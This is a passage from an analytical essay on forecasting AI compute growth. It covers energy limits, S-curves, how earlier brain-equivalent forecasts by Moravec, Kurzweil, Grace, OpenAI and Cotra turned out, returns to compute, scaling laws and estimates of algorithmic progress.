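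Premise 2 is a forecast of what people will do, so an agreement among a few governments could stop the doubling as surely as physical limits could, though critics of the argument sometimes treat politics only as a source of delay. Defenders can answer that governments would most likely make such an agreement because of a widespread belief that the next doublings would change the world, so it would be poor evidence against the dilemma.

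### Physical limits

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that computing needs. An H100 uses 700 watts to perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. By Landauer's principle, erasing eight bits takes at least 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules or so, roughly 15 million times less. A chip that erased as many bits as real multiplication circuits do would need about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per operation, still roughly 180,000 times less than an H100. If energy efficiency improved 25% a year, chips would take more than fifty years to close even the smaller gap. Landauer's principle therefore does little to limit the next nine doublings.

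Present transistor technology will reach its efficiency limit earlier. Nearly all processors use a design called CMOS, in which each switching event charges or drains tiny wires and transistor gates, and some current leaks even when nothing switches. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, added up the minimum energy for these losses and estimated that CMOS chips could become about two hundred times more efficient than the processors of the time. If efficiency improves 25% a year, chips would reach that limit in the late 2040s. If the same ratio applied to the 5,500 GW needed for the crossing, the chips would draw under 30 GW. So the physics of silicon doesn't rule out a computer for every brain, though nobody has shown that engineers can get close to the limit at a reasonable price.

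Hardware has run into limits before. For decades engineers could shrink transistors and run them faster without making chips hotter. In the early 2000s this stopped working, and clock speeds stalled at around 3.5 GHz. Chipmakers then put more processors on each chip, and total speed kept growing. Kurzweil, whose chart covers five technologies from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits, expects a new one to take over whenever an old one nears its limits. The record supports him so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next change. The transistor already existed when vacuum tubes reached their limits, whereas no replacement for silicon transistors is in mass production now.

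### Exponentials and S-curves

Growth that approaches a ceiling usually follows an S-curve, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, then levels off. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time at which y reaches half of K. The growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K). When y is 1% of its ceiling, the curve grows 1% more slowly than a pure exponential, a difference too small to detect in real data.

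Suppose quarterly chip sales follow an S-curve and initially double every nine months. At a tenth of the ceiling, the doubling time would be ten months. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the doubling time since 2022 runs from six to eight months, so a one-month change would be hard to distinguish from noise. At a fifth of the ceiling, the doubling time would be just over eleven months, and careful analysts might begin to agree that growth was slowing. Sales would reach half the ceiling only a year and a half later. So sales can appear to grow exponentially for most of the climb, with little warning before the growth ends.

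People can also see an S-curve where there is none. Sales growth fell from about sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold in 2024, which halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who read that slowdown as a logistic curve would have concluded that sales were halfway to a ceiling of just under four million H100e a quarter. Sales reached about four million in the last quarter of 2025 and have kept growing. Epoch AI has found only weak signs of a further slowdown.

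Four years of growth in chip sales, with a slowdown since 2023, don't show whether the growth will continue or is about to end. Better evidence has to come from order books, building sites, factory capacity and budgets.

### Forecasts to about 2030

The forecasts that use such evidence show growth slowing. In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that AI data centres would reach 435 GW by 2030. Europe 2031 starts from that forecast but assumes that the shortage of EUV machines will slow the build-out, from about 2.2-fold growth a year in 2026 to 1.25-fold by 2031. It projects 370 GW by 2031, more than ten times the level at the start of 2026. Making enough chips for this would take nearly half of the chip industry's EUV capacity.

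These forecasts are of power rather than computing speed. If computing per watt rises by 25% a year, both imply a stock of 700 to 750 million H100e, which would equal the computing power of about a tenth of all human brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain. If power and efficiency then both kept growing by 25% a year, the stock would match all human brains around 2036. The spending calculation with 49% growth in price-performance gives a similar date, though the two calculations share some assumptions about chips.

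Extrapolating the trend gives a much larger number. Epoch AI still measured 2.5-fold growth a year in sales in November 2026. If the stock grew at that rate until the end of 2030, it would reach about two billion H100e. If chips became 25% more efficient each year, that stock would need about 960 GW, more than the output of every EUV machine through 2031. At the 43% a year seen at the record data centres, it would need about 490 GW, which is possible if AI takes a little over half of the machines' capacity. Whether the nine-month doubling can last to 2030 therefore depends heavily on how fast chips become more efficient, which has received far less attention than funding.

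The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030: it slows because of shortages of data or energy, continues at its current rate, or accelerates dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Forecasts of the compute stock now exist for the first two paths, and they differ by less than a factor of three in 2030. After that, forecasters have no chip orders to draw on, and the two forecasts diverge quickly. At B = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, though, even the slower one reaches the crossing within about five years of 2031, provided that chips keep improving.

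## How earlier compute forecasts turned out

Since the 1970s, people have used the growth of computing power to predict when machines would become intelligent, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Other forecasts are old enough to compare their assumed growth with actual growth. Some forecasters expected too much too soon, and others expected far too little.

### The price of a brain's worth of hardware

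In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI (a machine with general human-level intelligence) to arrive at about the same time. Supercomputers had reached it by 2002, when Japan's Earth Simulator was performing about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Eliezer Yudkowsky praises the hardware forecast in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an invented dialogue with earlier forecasters, but gives 2008 as the year it came true. Strong AI did not arrive by 2010. The hardware trend held, but premise 4, that software would use the hardware about as well as brains use theirs, failed.

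Ten years later Moravec raised his brain figure to 10¹⁴ instructions per second and expected home computers to reach it before 2030. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022 at $1,599, performs about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. This forecast was also slightly too cautious about hardware. But the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold only fairly small AI models, and a home computer with one does not have human abilities.

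Solomonoff's forecast looks like the most accurate of these, but only because two errors cancelled. He assumed that enough compute to match one brain had a price of $10 million in 1985, and that this price would halve every four years. That gives about $10,000 in 2025, or nearly $30,000 after inflation. If a brain needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100e matches one brain, and the average price of an H100e in 2025 was $15,000. But in 1985, $10 million bought roughly 10⁹ FLOP/s, so by the same estimate his starting price was about a million times too low. The price of compute then halved roughly every year and a half, much faster than he assumed.

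Kurzweil did worst on price. His curve in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* shows $1,000 buying 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for one brain, around 2023. AI chips cost about $30,000 per H100-equivalent (H100e) that year. At the H100's 8-bit speed, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s takes five H100e, which cost about $150,000, or 150 times his forecast. The more recent TPU v7 costs Google $5,000 per H100e, which would still put the price at $25,000.

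By 2025 the market price of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s had fallen to about $76,000. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, $1,000 will buy that much around 2036, and if it improves by 30% a year, around 2042. Those dates would make Kurzweil's forecast of 2023 13 to 19 years early. On his curve, one cent buys a brain's worth of computing by 2037. He wrongly assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. His curve requires compute per dollar to double about once a year from 2005 to 2023, while growth of 30% a year doubles it every 2.6 years.

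The missed price forecast had little to do with when the AI systems of 2023 appeared. Those systems ran in data centres whose owners spent billions of dollars, rather than on what one person could buy for $1,000.

### The world's computers at 25% a year

Grace made the opposite error in 2016. In her most plausible projection, hardware grew by 25% a year and the number of machine brains stayed below the human population for more than fifty years.

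By March 2026, AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s were running. Together they could perform 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, which is 13 to 100 times what AI Impacts had estimated for all the world's computers in 2015. Growth of 25% a year would have multiplied the 2015 total by about ten. An H100 runs about fifteen times slower in the 32-bit arithmetic that was usual in 2015, so the comparison overstates the growth in that respect, but it also leaves out every computer in 2026 other than AI chips.

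Grace's line gives 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s for early 2026, which is surprisingly close to the actual level, but her growth rate was too low. The stock of AI chips tripled in 2025. If it kept doubling every nine months, it would match all human brains in 2040, 45 years before her line does, even at her figure of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s per brain. If it doubled every two years, it would get there around 2063, still within her fifty years.

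She took her 25% growth rate from AI Impacts, whose figures covered all the world's computers. This was the wrong series for the question, because AI chips were still a tiny part of the total in 2015 and their growth hardly affected it. The computing power of AI chips has so far grown faster than even her highest projection of 86% a year.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

In "AI and Compute" (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI estimated the FLOP used to train each of the best-known AI systems since 2012. They found that the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold in just over five years, doubling every 3.4 months. They thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term, but they did not project it to a particular date.

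If the computing used in the largest training runs doubles every 3.4 months, it grows about 11.5-fold a year. Suppose the largest run cost $10 million in 2018 and each dollar bought 40% more computing every year. The cost of the largest run would then rise about eightfold a year, to $26 trillion in 2025 and $215 trillion in 2026, nearly twice gross world product. Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology made a similar calculation in 2022 and concluded that the trend was unsustainable.

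By 2020, the compute used in the largest training runs was no longer doubling every 3.4 months. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, at about 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI had estimated about as much for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in 2017. If the trend had held, the record would have risen several hundredfold between the two.

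One reason for the early speed is that developers started with very little compute. AlexNet, the image-recognition network at the start of the series, trained on two gaming cards for less than a week. Researchers could multiply that compute many times over by using hardware that already existed, but only once. Since 2020 the compute in frontier training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI figures that Astral Codex Ten cites. That is a doubling every six and a half months, about half the speed of the earlier trend.

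### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy, finished a long report on when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She did not compare the world's computers with the world's brains. She asked when a single project could afford to train such a system:

1. Estimate how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of 2020, using several comparisons with biology, the "anchors".
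2. Lower that number every year as researchers find more efficient algorithms.
3. Project how many FLOP the largest project could buy each year, from its spending and the price of compute.
4. Find the year in which the FLOP that the project can buy reach the FLOP that it needs.

Most of the anchors start from the computing power of a human brain and differ in the length of the tasks the system must learn to plan, from seconds to years. The most extreme assumes training would take as much computation as the nervous systems of all animals performed during evolution. Cotra then took a weighted average of the anchors. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

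In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative even if it couldn't automate science in general. She had also overestimated the price of compute in 2020 by nearly a factor of ten. She assumed that prices halve every two and a half years, so a tenfold error equals about eight years of falling prices. But her full model also included rising spending and improving algorithms, so the error shifted its forecast by much less.

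### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought that no correction of this kind could fix the method. In his dialogue he tells Moravec that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how fast people learn about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power it takes to build such an AI at each level of knowledge. He argues that a reliable forecast needs all three. The supply of computing power is easy to plot, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and "we know almost nothing" about how the computing power required depends on knowledge.

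He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if everybody knew the law was true, they would know only that the danger was growing, not when the world would end, because nobody knows the minimum IQ today.

Yudkowsky also denies that the brain is a good guide to the compute required. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can do only a few steps in sequence and has to do enormous numbers in parallel. A chip can do billions of steps a second in sequence. Since fast sequential hardware can simulate slow parallel hardware but not the reverse, he is confident that a good enough designer could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations per second than a brain.

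Defenders of the method can accept most of this. If a clever designer needs less compute than a brain, the brain-based estimate is too high and the date it gives is too late. Defenders can then no longer call that date a median forecast, but they can still treat it as a rough latest date. This still assumes people will know how to train such a system by then, and Yudkowsky says nobody can plot that knowledge.

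### Which input was most wrong?

Astral Codex Ten compares the growth rates in Cotra's report, and in a 2023 model by Tom Davidson that built on it, with what Epoch AI has measured since 2020. The comparison uses effective compute, which is the FLOP in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, made up of 3.6-fold growth in physical compute and threefold growth in efficiency. (That the two figures of 3.6 agree is a coincidence.)

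Earlier forecasts came close on spending and the price of compute, but they left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Their largest error by far was in algorithmic progress, which they put at 30% a year and Epoch AI measured at 200%.

Cotra had said that she researched algorithmic progress less than any other part of her model. Her main source was a study by Hernandez and a colleague at OpenAI, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's results halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. Cotra assumed slower progress because she thought researchers improve faster on narrow tasks with clear scores than on transformative AI. If she had used the 16-month figure, she would have estimated progress of about 70% a year, still far below 200%.

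A simplified version of the model shows how much this mattered. GPT-3 took 10²³ FLOP, and Astral Codex Ten describes the distance to transformative AI in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude. At constant growth, the time needed is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor:

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's rates | 3.6-fold | 21.6 |
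| The same, with measured algorithmic progress | 8.3-fold | 13.1 |
| All measured rates | 10.7-fold | 11.7 |

One wrong input accounts for most of the difference. Cotra's own median was later than the first row implies, partly because growth in her report slows once spending becomes very large. In 2025 John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, which moved its forecast for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. The forecast moved to about 2030 only when he also updated the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could automate.

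*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the compute required was the input Cotra got seriously wrong. It particularly criticizes the evolutionary anchor, more than 90% of which comes from the nervous systems of nematode worms. Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel, and that keeping only the most plausible one would barely change the forecast. The reply objects that a method that produces absurd extremes gives no reason to trust its middle estimates.

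The reply also explains why combining rough guesses often works and why it might not here. If a calculation multiplies five guesses and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel, and the result is typically wrong by a factor of less than five. But if one guess is wrong by a factor of a million, the result will be far off even if the other four are accurate.

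Alexander has the better evidence, because people have measured the error in the estimate of algorithmic progress, but nobody can measure the error in the estimate of the compute required until somebody trains a transformative system. For the same reason, the revised date of about 2030 cannot show that the anchors were right. Crox reached it partly by cutting the compute required about 5,000-fold, based on his own estimate of how much AI research the systems of late 2024 could automate, and that estimate could be wrong too. Alexander and Yudkowsky also disagree less than they seem to. More efficient algorithms lower the compute required, so underestimating algorithmic progress is one way of being wrong about Yudkowsky's second and third factors.

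They also disagree about whether methods have shifted in a way that Cotra's model could not represent. Since 2024, developers have got much better results by letting models reason for longer before they answer, which uses compute after training rather than during it. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* quotes an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-5 took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is only two and a half times as much as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used roughly a hundred times more than the one before. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter agreed, calling it a one-time gain worth about two years, because running a model for ever longer soon costs more than hiring a person.

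Yudkowsky got the direction right. He expected human-level AI well before 2050, either because current methods would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or because people would find better ones in the meantime. So far, current methods have improved faster than she expected.

### Errors in both directions

| Forecast | What it assumed | What followed | Direction | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Strong AI when supercomputers reach 10¹³ operations per second | Hardware by 2002, no strong AI by 2010 | Too early | Software left out |
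| Kurzweil, 2005 | Compute per dollar doubles yearly, then faster | Growth nearer 30–50% a year | Too early | Trend broke |
| Grace, 2016 | All computers grow 25% a year | AI chips tripled in 2025 | Too late | Wrong series, and AI spending sped up |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Training runs double every 3.4 months | About 6.5 months since 2020 | Too early | Trend broke |
| Cotra, 2020 | Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year | 10.7-fold | Too late | Software progress set too low |

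Five forecasts are too few for statistics, and a different selection would change the balance of errors. But some of these forecasts were too early and others too late, so a reader cannot correct the next one by adding or subtracting ten years. Misjudging software contributed to errors in both directions. Moravec assumed that software would arrive along with the hardware, and it did not. Cotra allowed for software progress but set the rate too low.

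Errors in growth rates threw the forecasts off more than errors in brain figures did. In the simplified model above, a tenfold mistake in the compute required moves the date by less than two years at Cotra's and Davidson's rates, while the mistake in the rate of algorithmic progress moved it by more than eight years. Disputes about biological anchors have nevertheless mostly concerned the anchors rather than the growth rates.

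### Checks that would have helped

A forecaster can start by multiplying the projected compute by the projected cost per unit and comparing the result with GWP. This takes a few minutes and shows that a 3.4-month doubling could not have continued into 2026. AI Impacts caught Naik's overestimate in the same way. But the check gives only the latest date a trend could end. OpenAI's trend broke within about two years, long before any project had spent a noticeable share of GWP.

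It also helps to forecast spending, hardware prices and algorithms separately. Cotra did this, so Crox could later replace the wrong rates and keep the framework. A single curve fitted to the past, like Kurzweil's, doesn't show which part of the forecast has failed. Grace instead needed to split the total by type of machine, with one growth rate for AI chips and another for everything else.

Cotra's separate forecasts, however, used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued that the model was overconfident because it didn't give these quantities ranges that could change over time. With two more years of data, he also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. If Cotra had let algorithmic progress range from 30% to 200% a year, that alone would have made the time to close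 the gap in the simplified model vary from 13 to 22 years. She would have seen that the input she had researched least was among those that mattered most. Instead, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

Finally, forecasters can check their growth rates long before the predicted event is due. Cotra, who now works at METR, did so in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had published predictions for AI progress in 2026 on 14 January, and by early March she thought those for software engineering were much too conservative. She had made the same kind of mistake in 2020, but this time she found it within two months.

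## How much capability more computing buys

Yudkowsky criticized biological anchors on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a given ability requires. Researchers have addressed a narrower question by measuring how much better a program gets at one task when it has more computing power. Their results bear directly on premise 4, that software will use the hardware about as well as brains use theirs.

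### Chess ratings, weather forecasts and oil wells

Critics of the argument often cite chess. In a January 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Edward Felten reproduced a graph of chess programs' Elo ratings since the 1980s. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time. The programs' ratings rose in almost a straight line for more than thirty years, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. Felten thought most uses of computing were like this. He wrote that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades without changing the basic nature of human life.

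Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same pattern in five fields. They collected records of how much computing power people had used and how well they had done:

| Field | Gain that went with ten times more computing power | Variation in results that computing power explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
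| Go programs | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| US temperature forecasts, three days ahead | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Prediction of how proteins fold | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| BP's offshore exploration wells | Success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 33 |

In every field, performance rose by a roughly fixed amount each time computing power multiplied by ten, so exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvement.

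In some of these fields, each improvement takes many times more calculation. If each chess player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions takes eight times as much calculation. A model with boxes one kilometre wide, a common goal among forecasters, would need about 2,000 times the computing power.

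At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, the stock of AI chips would have to grow 410-fold to match the computing power of all human brains. On these estimates, that growth would add about 630 Elo points to a chess program and make a three-day temperature forecast less than one degree more accurate. The estimates seriously weaken the case that reaching this point would change the world.

The percentages in the table probably overstate what computing power did by itself, because algorithms improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues argue that computing power did cause gains, since engineers test its effect directly. Weather agencies, for example, let a forecast run for twice the permitted time to measure the improvement. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, expected about 200 Elo points from every tenfold gain in speed. But Thompson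 and colleagues also cite a study which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, because better software made up for the slower hardware.

The oil result rests on one company, BP. Thompson and colleagues had meant to study four, but two had too little data and they did not trust Chevron's. BP's wells got harder to find as the easy sites ran out, which lowered its success rate by 14 points a year at a given level of computing power. Its computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which would have added some 11 points a year. On those figures, two decades of exponential growth in computing power did not quite offset the increasing difficulty of finding wells.

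### Straight lines and exponentials

Whether returns look diminishing depends partly on the scale. Elo is a logarithmic scale of odds, on which a player with a 400-point lead should score ten times as much as the opponent. The 242 points gained from ten times more computing power therefore multiply a chess program's odds against a fixed opponent by about four. If computing power grows exponentially, so do these odds, even though the same programs' Elo ratings follow Felten's straight line.

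Measurements of recent AI models have the same ambiguity. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Over the same period, METR's tests show exponential growth in the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a person would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster after the appearance of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

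The index grows linearly for much the same reason as Elo ratings do. In a similar index that Epoch AI built for mathematics, each extra point of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a given problem by a constant. A steady gain of 14 points a year can therefore mean that models' odds of solving hard problems are growing exponentially.

None of these scales measures what the ability is worth. A task that takes a person eight hours may be worth as much as eight one-hour tasks, much more if nobody can split it up, or less if the eight hours are mostly routine. Felten's argument is strongest where results have a natural unit that people care about, such as degrees of error or dry wells. For chess programs and language models, we can learn little from the shape of the curve without evidence of what people gain from each step.

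The curve for language models also covers only some kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress since 2023. Progress on three of them jumped when reasoning models arrived, then continued at two to three times its earlier rate. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and so train models automatically. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but there was only about a year of earlier data, so the test could easily have missed one. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML problem and no outside tools, and developers have not trained for such conditions. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are hard to check, either.

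### When a small advantage is enough

The essayist Gwern makes a different objection to the argument from diminishing returns. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern accepts that each step up in ability may take more resources than the last but denies that the consequences must therefore be small. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, had a rating 476 points above the highest ever reached by Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player ever. By the Elo formula, and ignoring draws, Komodo would win about 94% of games against Carlsen at his peak and 99.8% of five-game matches. The figures of Thompson and colleagues imply that a gap of that size takes about a hundredfold increase in computing power. The gap is enough to win nearly every match, even if 476 points may seem a poor return on that increase.

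*Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a similar point about animals. A human has 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat, which has about 760 million. Each extra neuron may well have added less capability than the one before, yet humans have remade the planet. A factor of 113 is less than seven doublings, fewer than the stock of AI chips needs to reach the crossing. The comparison is only suggestive, because human brains differ from cats' brains in more than size, and language lets people pass on what they learn.

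Some critics argue instead from computational complexity, the theory of how fast the work grows as a problem gets bigger. They say a superhuman AI would soon run into the same limits as people do. For example, every known method for finding the exact shortest route through a list of cities can take impossibly long once the list is long enough. But people rarely need the exact answer. Researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. To outdo its rivals, an AI would only need to find better approximations than theirs.

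A small advantage in capability can matter a great deal in contests, where a trader, hacker or general who is slightly better than the opposition can win almost everything. It matters less in problems without an opponent. Making a temperature forecast a third of a degree more accurate brings a benefit of about that size, and whether a drug cures patients doesn't depend on whether its designers beat another team. World-changing events could come from either kind of gain, but the Industrial Revolution consisted largely of the second kind, such as cheaper cloth, iron and power.

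### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers can plot the return to compute quite precisely. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model reads a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token. Its loss measures how bad the predictions are. Researchers found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, and they call this curve a scaling law. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, writes it as:

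L(C) ≈ E + K × C^(−κ)

L is the loss, C is the training compute, and K is a constant. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because no one can predict text perfectly. κ sets how quickly the returns diminish. C is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of training tokens. The curve assumes that developers split each increase in compute between a larger model and more text in the best proportion.

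In one illustration, Lu sets κ at 0.063, so ten times more compute removes about 13.5% of the loss above E. Halving the loss above E takes about 60,000 times more compute. The largest training runs would reach that increase in almost nine years if their compute keeps growing 3.6-fold a year, as it has since 2020. Lu concludes that continued progress depends on repeatedly making compute cheaper through better chips and software.

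We can learn little about what a model can do from a fall in loss alone. Comparing models that differ mainly in compute is more useful. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* does this with eight models from Meta's Llama 3 family, which came out within eight months of one another and range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It derives a rough rule for how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, performed as well as the rule predicts or better.

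*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a similar comparison using METR's task-length measure and two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, task length rose roughly as a power of training compute, over about four orders of magnitude. If that relationship is real, each doubling of compute can lengthen the tasks a model can complete by the same percentage, even when the loss barely changes. The evidence is limited because it covers only two families, most of the task lengths are estimated from other benchmarks, and the curve flattens somewhat for the largest models.

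### Better algorithms

Developers also get more from the same compute by improving their algorithms. Algorithmic progress is the input that earlier forecasts got most wrong, and it remains hard to measure. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies annual growth of about 1.5-fold in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold in spending and threefold in algorithmic efficiency. The result is growth in effective compute of about 11-fold a year, which the report rounds down to ten. It also cites a later estimate that algorithms improve sixfold a year.

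Other estimates differ widely. Whitfill and colleagues infer about 3.5-fold a year from their comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a direct check for newer models that match an older one while using less training compute. The savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but the paper calls this method quite unreliable.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a low estimate of the gains in training efficiency from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models and removed well-known improvements one at a time. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times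 as efficient, because their effects partly overlapped. Adding other innovations from the literature still left the total under 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year.

Gundlach and colleagues think that most of the missing gains appear only at large scale. The biggest improvement was the switch around 2017 from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. They extrapolated the advantage to about 77-fold for the largest training runs of 2017. When they extended such curves to the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Almost 90% of it, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the transformer and from a better rule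 for dividing compute between model size and data.

This makes measured "algorithmic progress" depend on the baseline. Suppose nobody had a new idea after 2017 but training runs kept growing. Transformers would seem to become more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, but would show no progress when compared with the transformer of 2017. Genewein and colleagues take the more usual view that the gains come mostly from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues experimented on models with fewer than 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones, so their extrapolation could be far off.

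If hardware and spending grow as Genewein and colleagues assume, effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year when algorithms improve 1.5-fold a year, and 22.5-fold when they improve sixfold. Over five years, this disagreement about algorithms changes the forecast by a factor of about a thousand. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, algorithmic progress would also slow down whenever training runs stopped growing, and algorithmic progress and larger training runs could not substitute for each other.

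Better efficiency also lowers the price of abilities that already exist. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing, the computing cost of a fixed piece of AI work would fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. Existing abilities become exponentially cheaper even if new ones at the frontier need exponentially more compute. Brain-equivalent counts leave out this fall in cost because they hold software efficiency fixed.

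### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

GPT-5 is the best-known example of capability rising without a larger training run. According to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI publication Transformer, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the hundredfold growth from one GPT model to the next, but it used far less. It probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about 138 for GPT-4.5. At 14 points a year, that gap equals more than ten months of progress.

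Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI took a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Ten times more pre-training had improved GPT-4.5's scores about as much as expected from the trend, but had not given it the coding ability that customers wanted most.

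GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. This is fair evidence against judging a model's abilities by the size of its training run alone, but weaker evidence that compute matters little. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 use much more compute when they answer, which the training figure leaves out. Developing better methods also took compute. According to Epoch AI, most of the compute OpenAI used in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or to serving users. Epoch AI also expected this reduction to be temporary, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

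### If compute grows more slowly

The spending ceiling and the shortage of chips make a slowdown in compute likely at some point. Whitfill and colleagues have modelled what this would do to METR's task lengths. They start from two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, and C is the compute used to train it. A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments, E, and β accounts for good ideas getting harder to find. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

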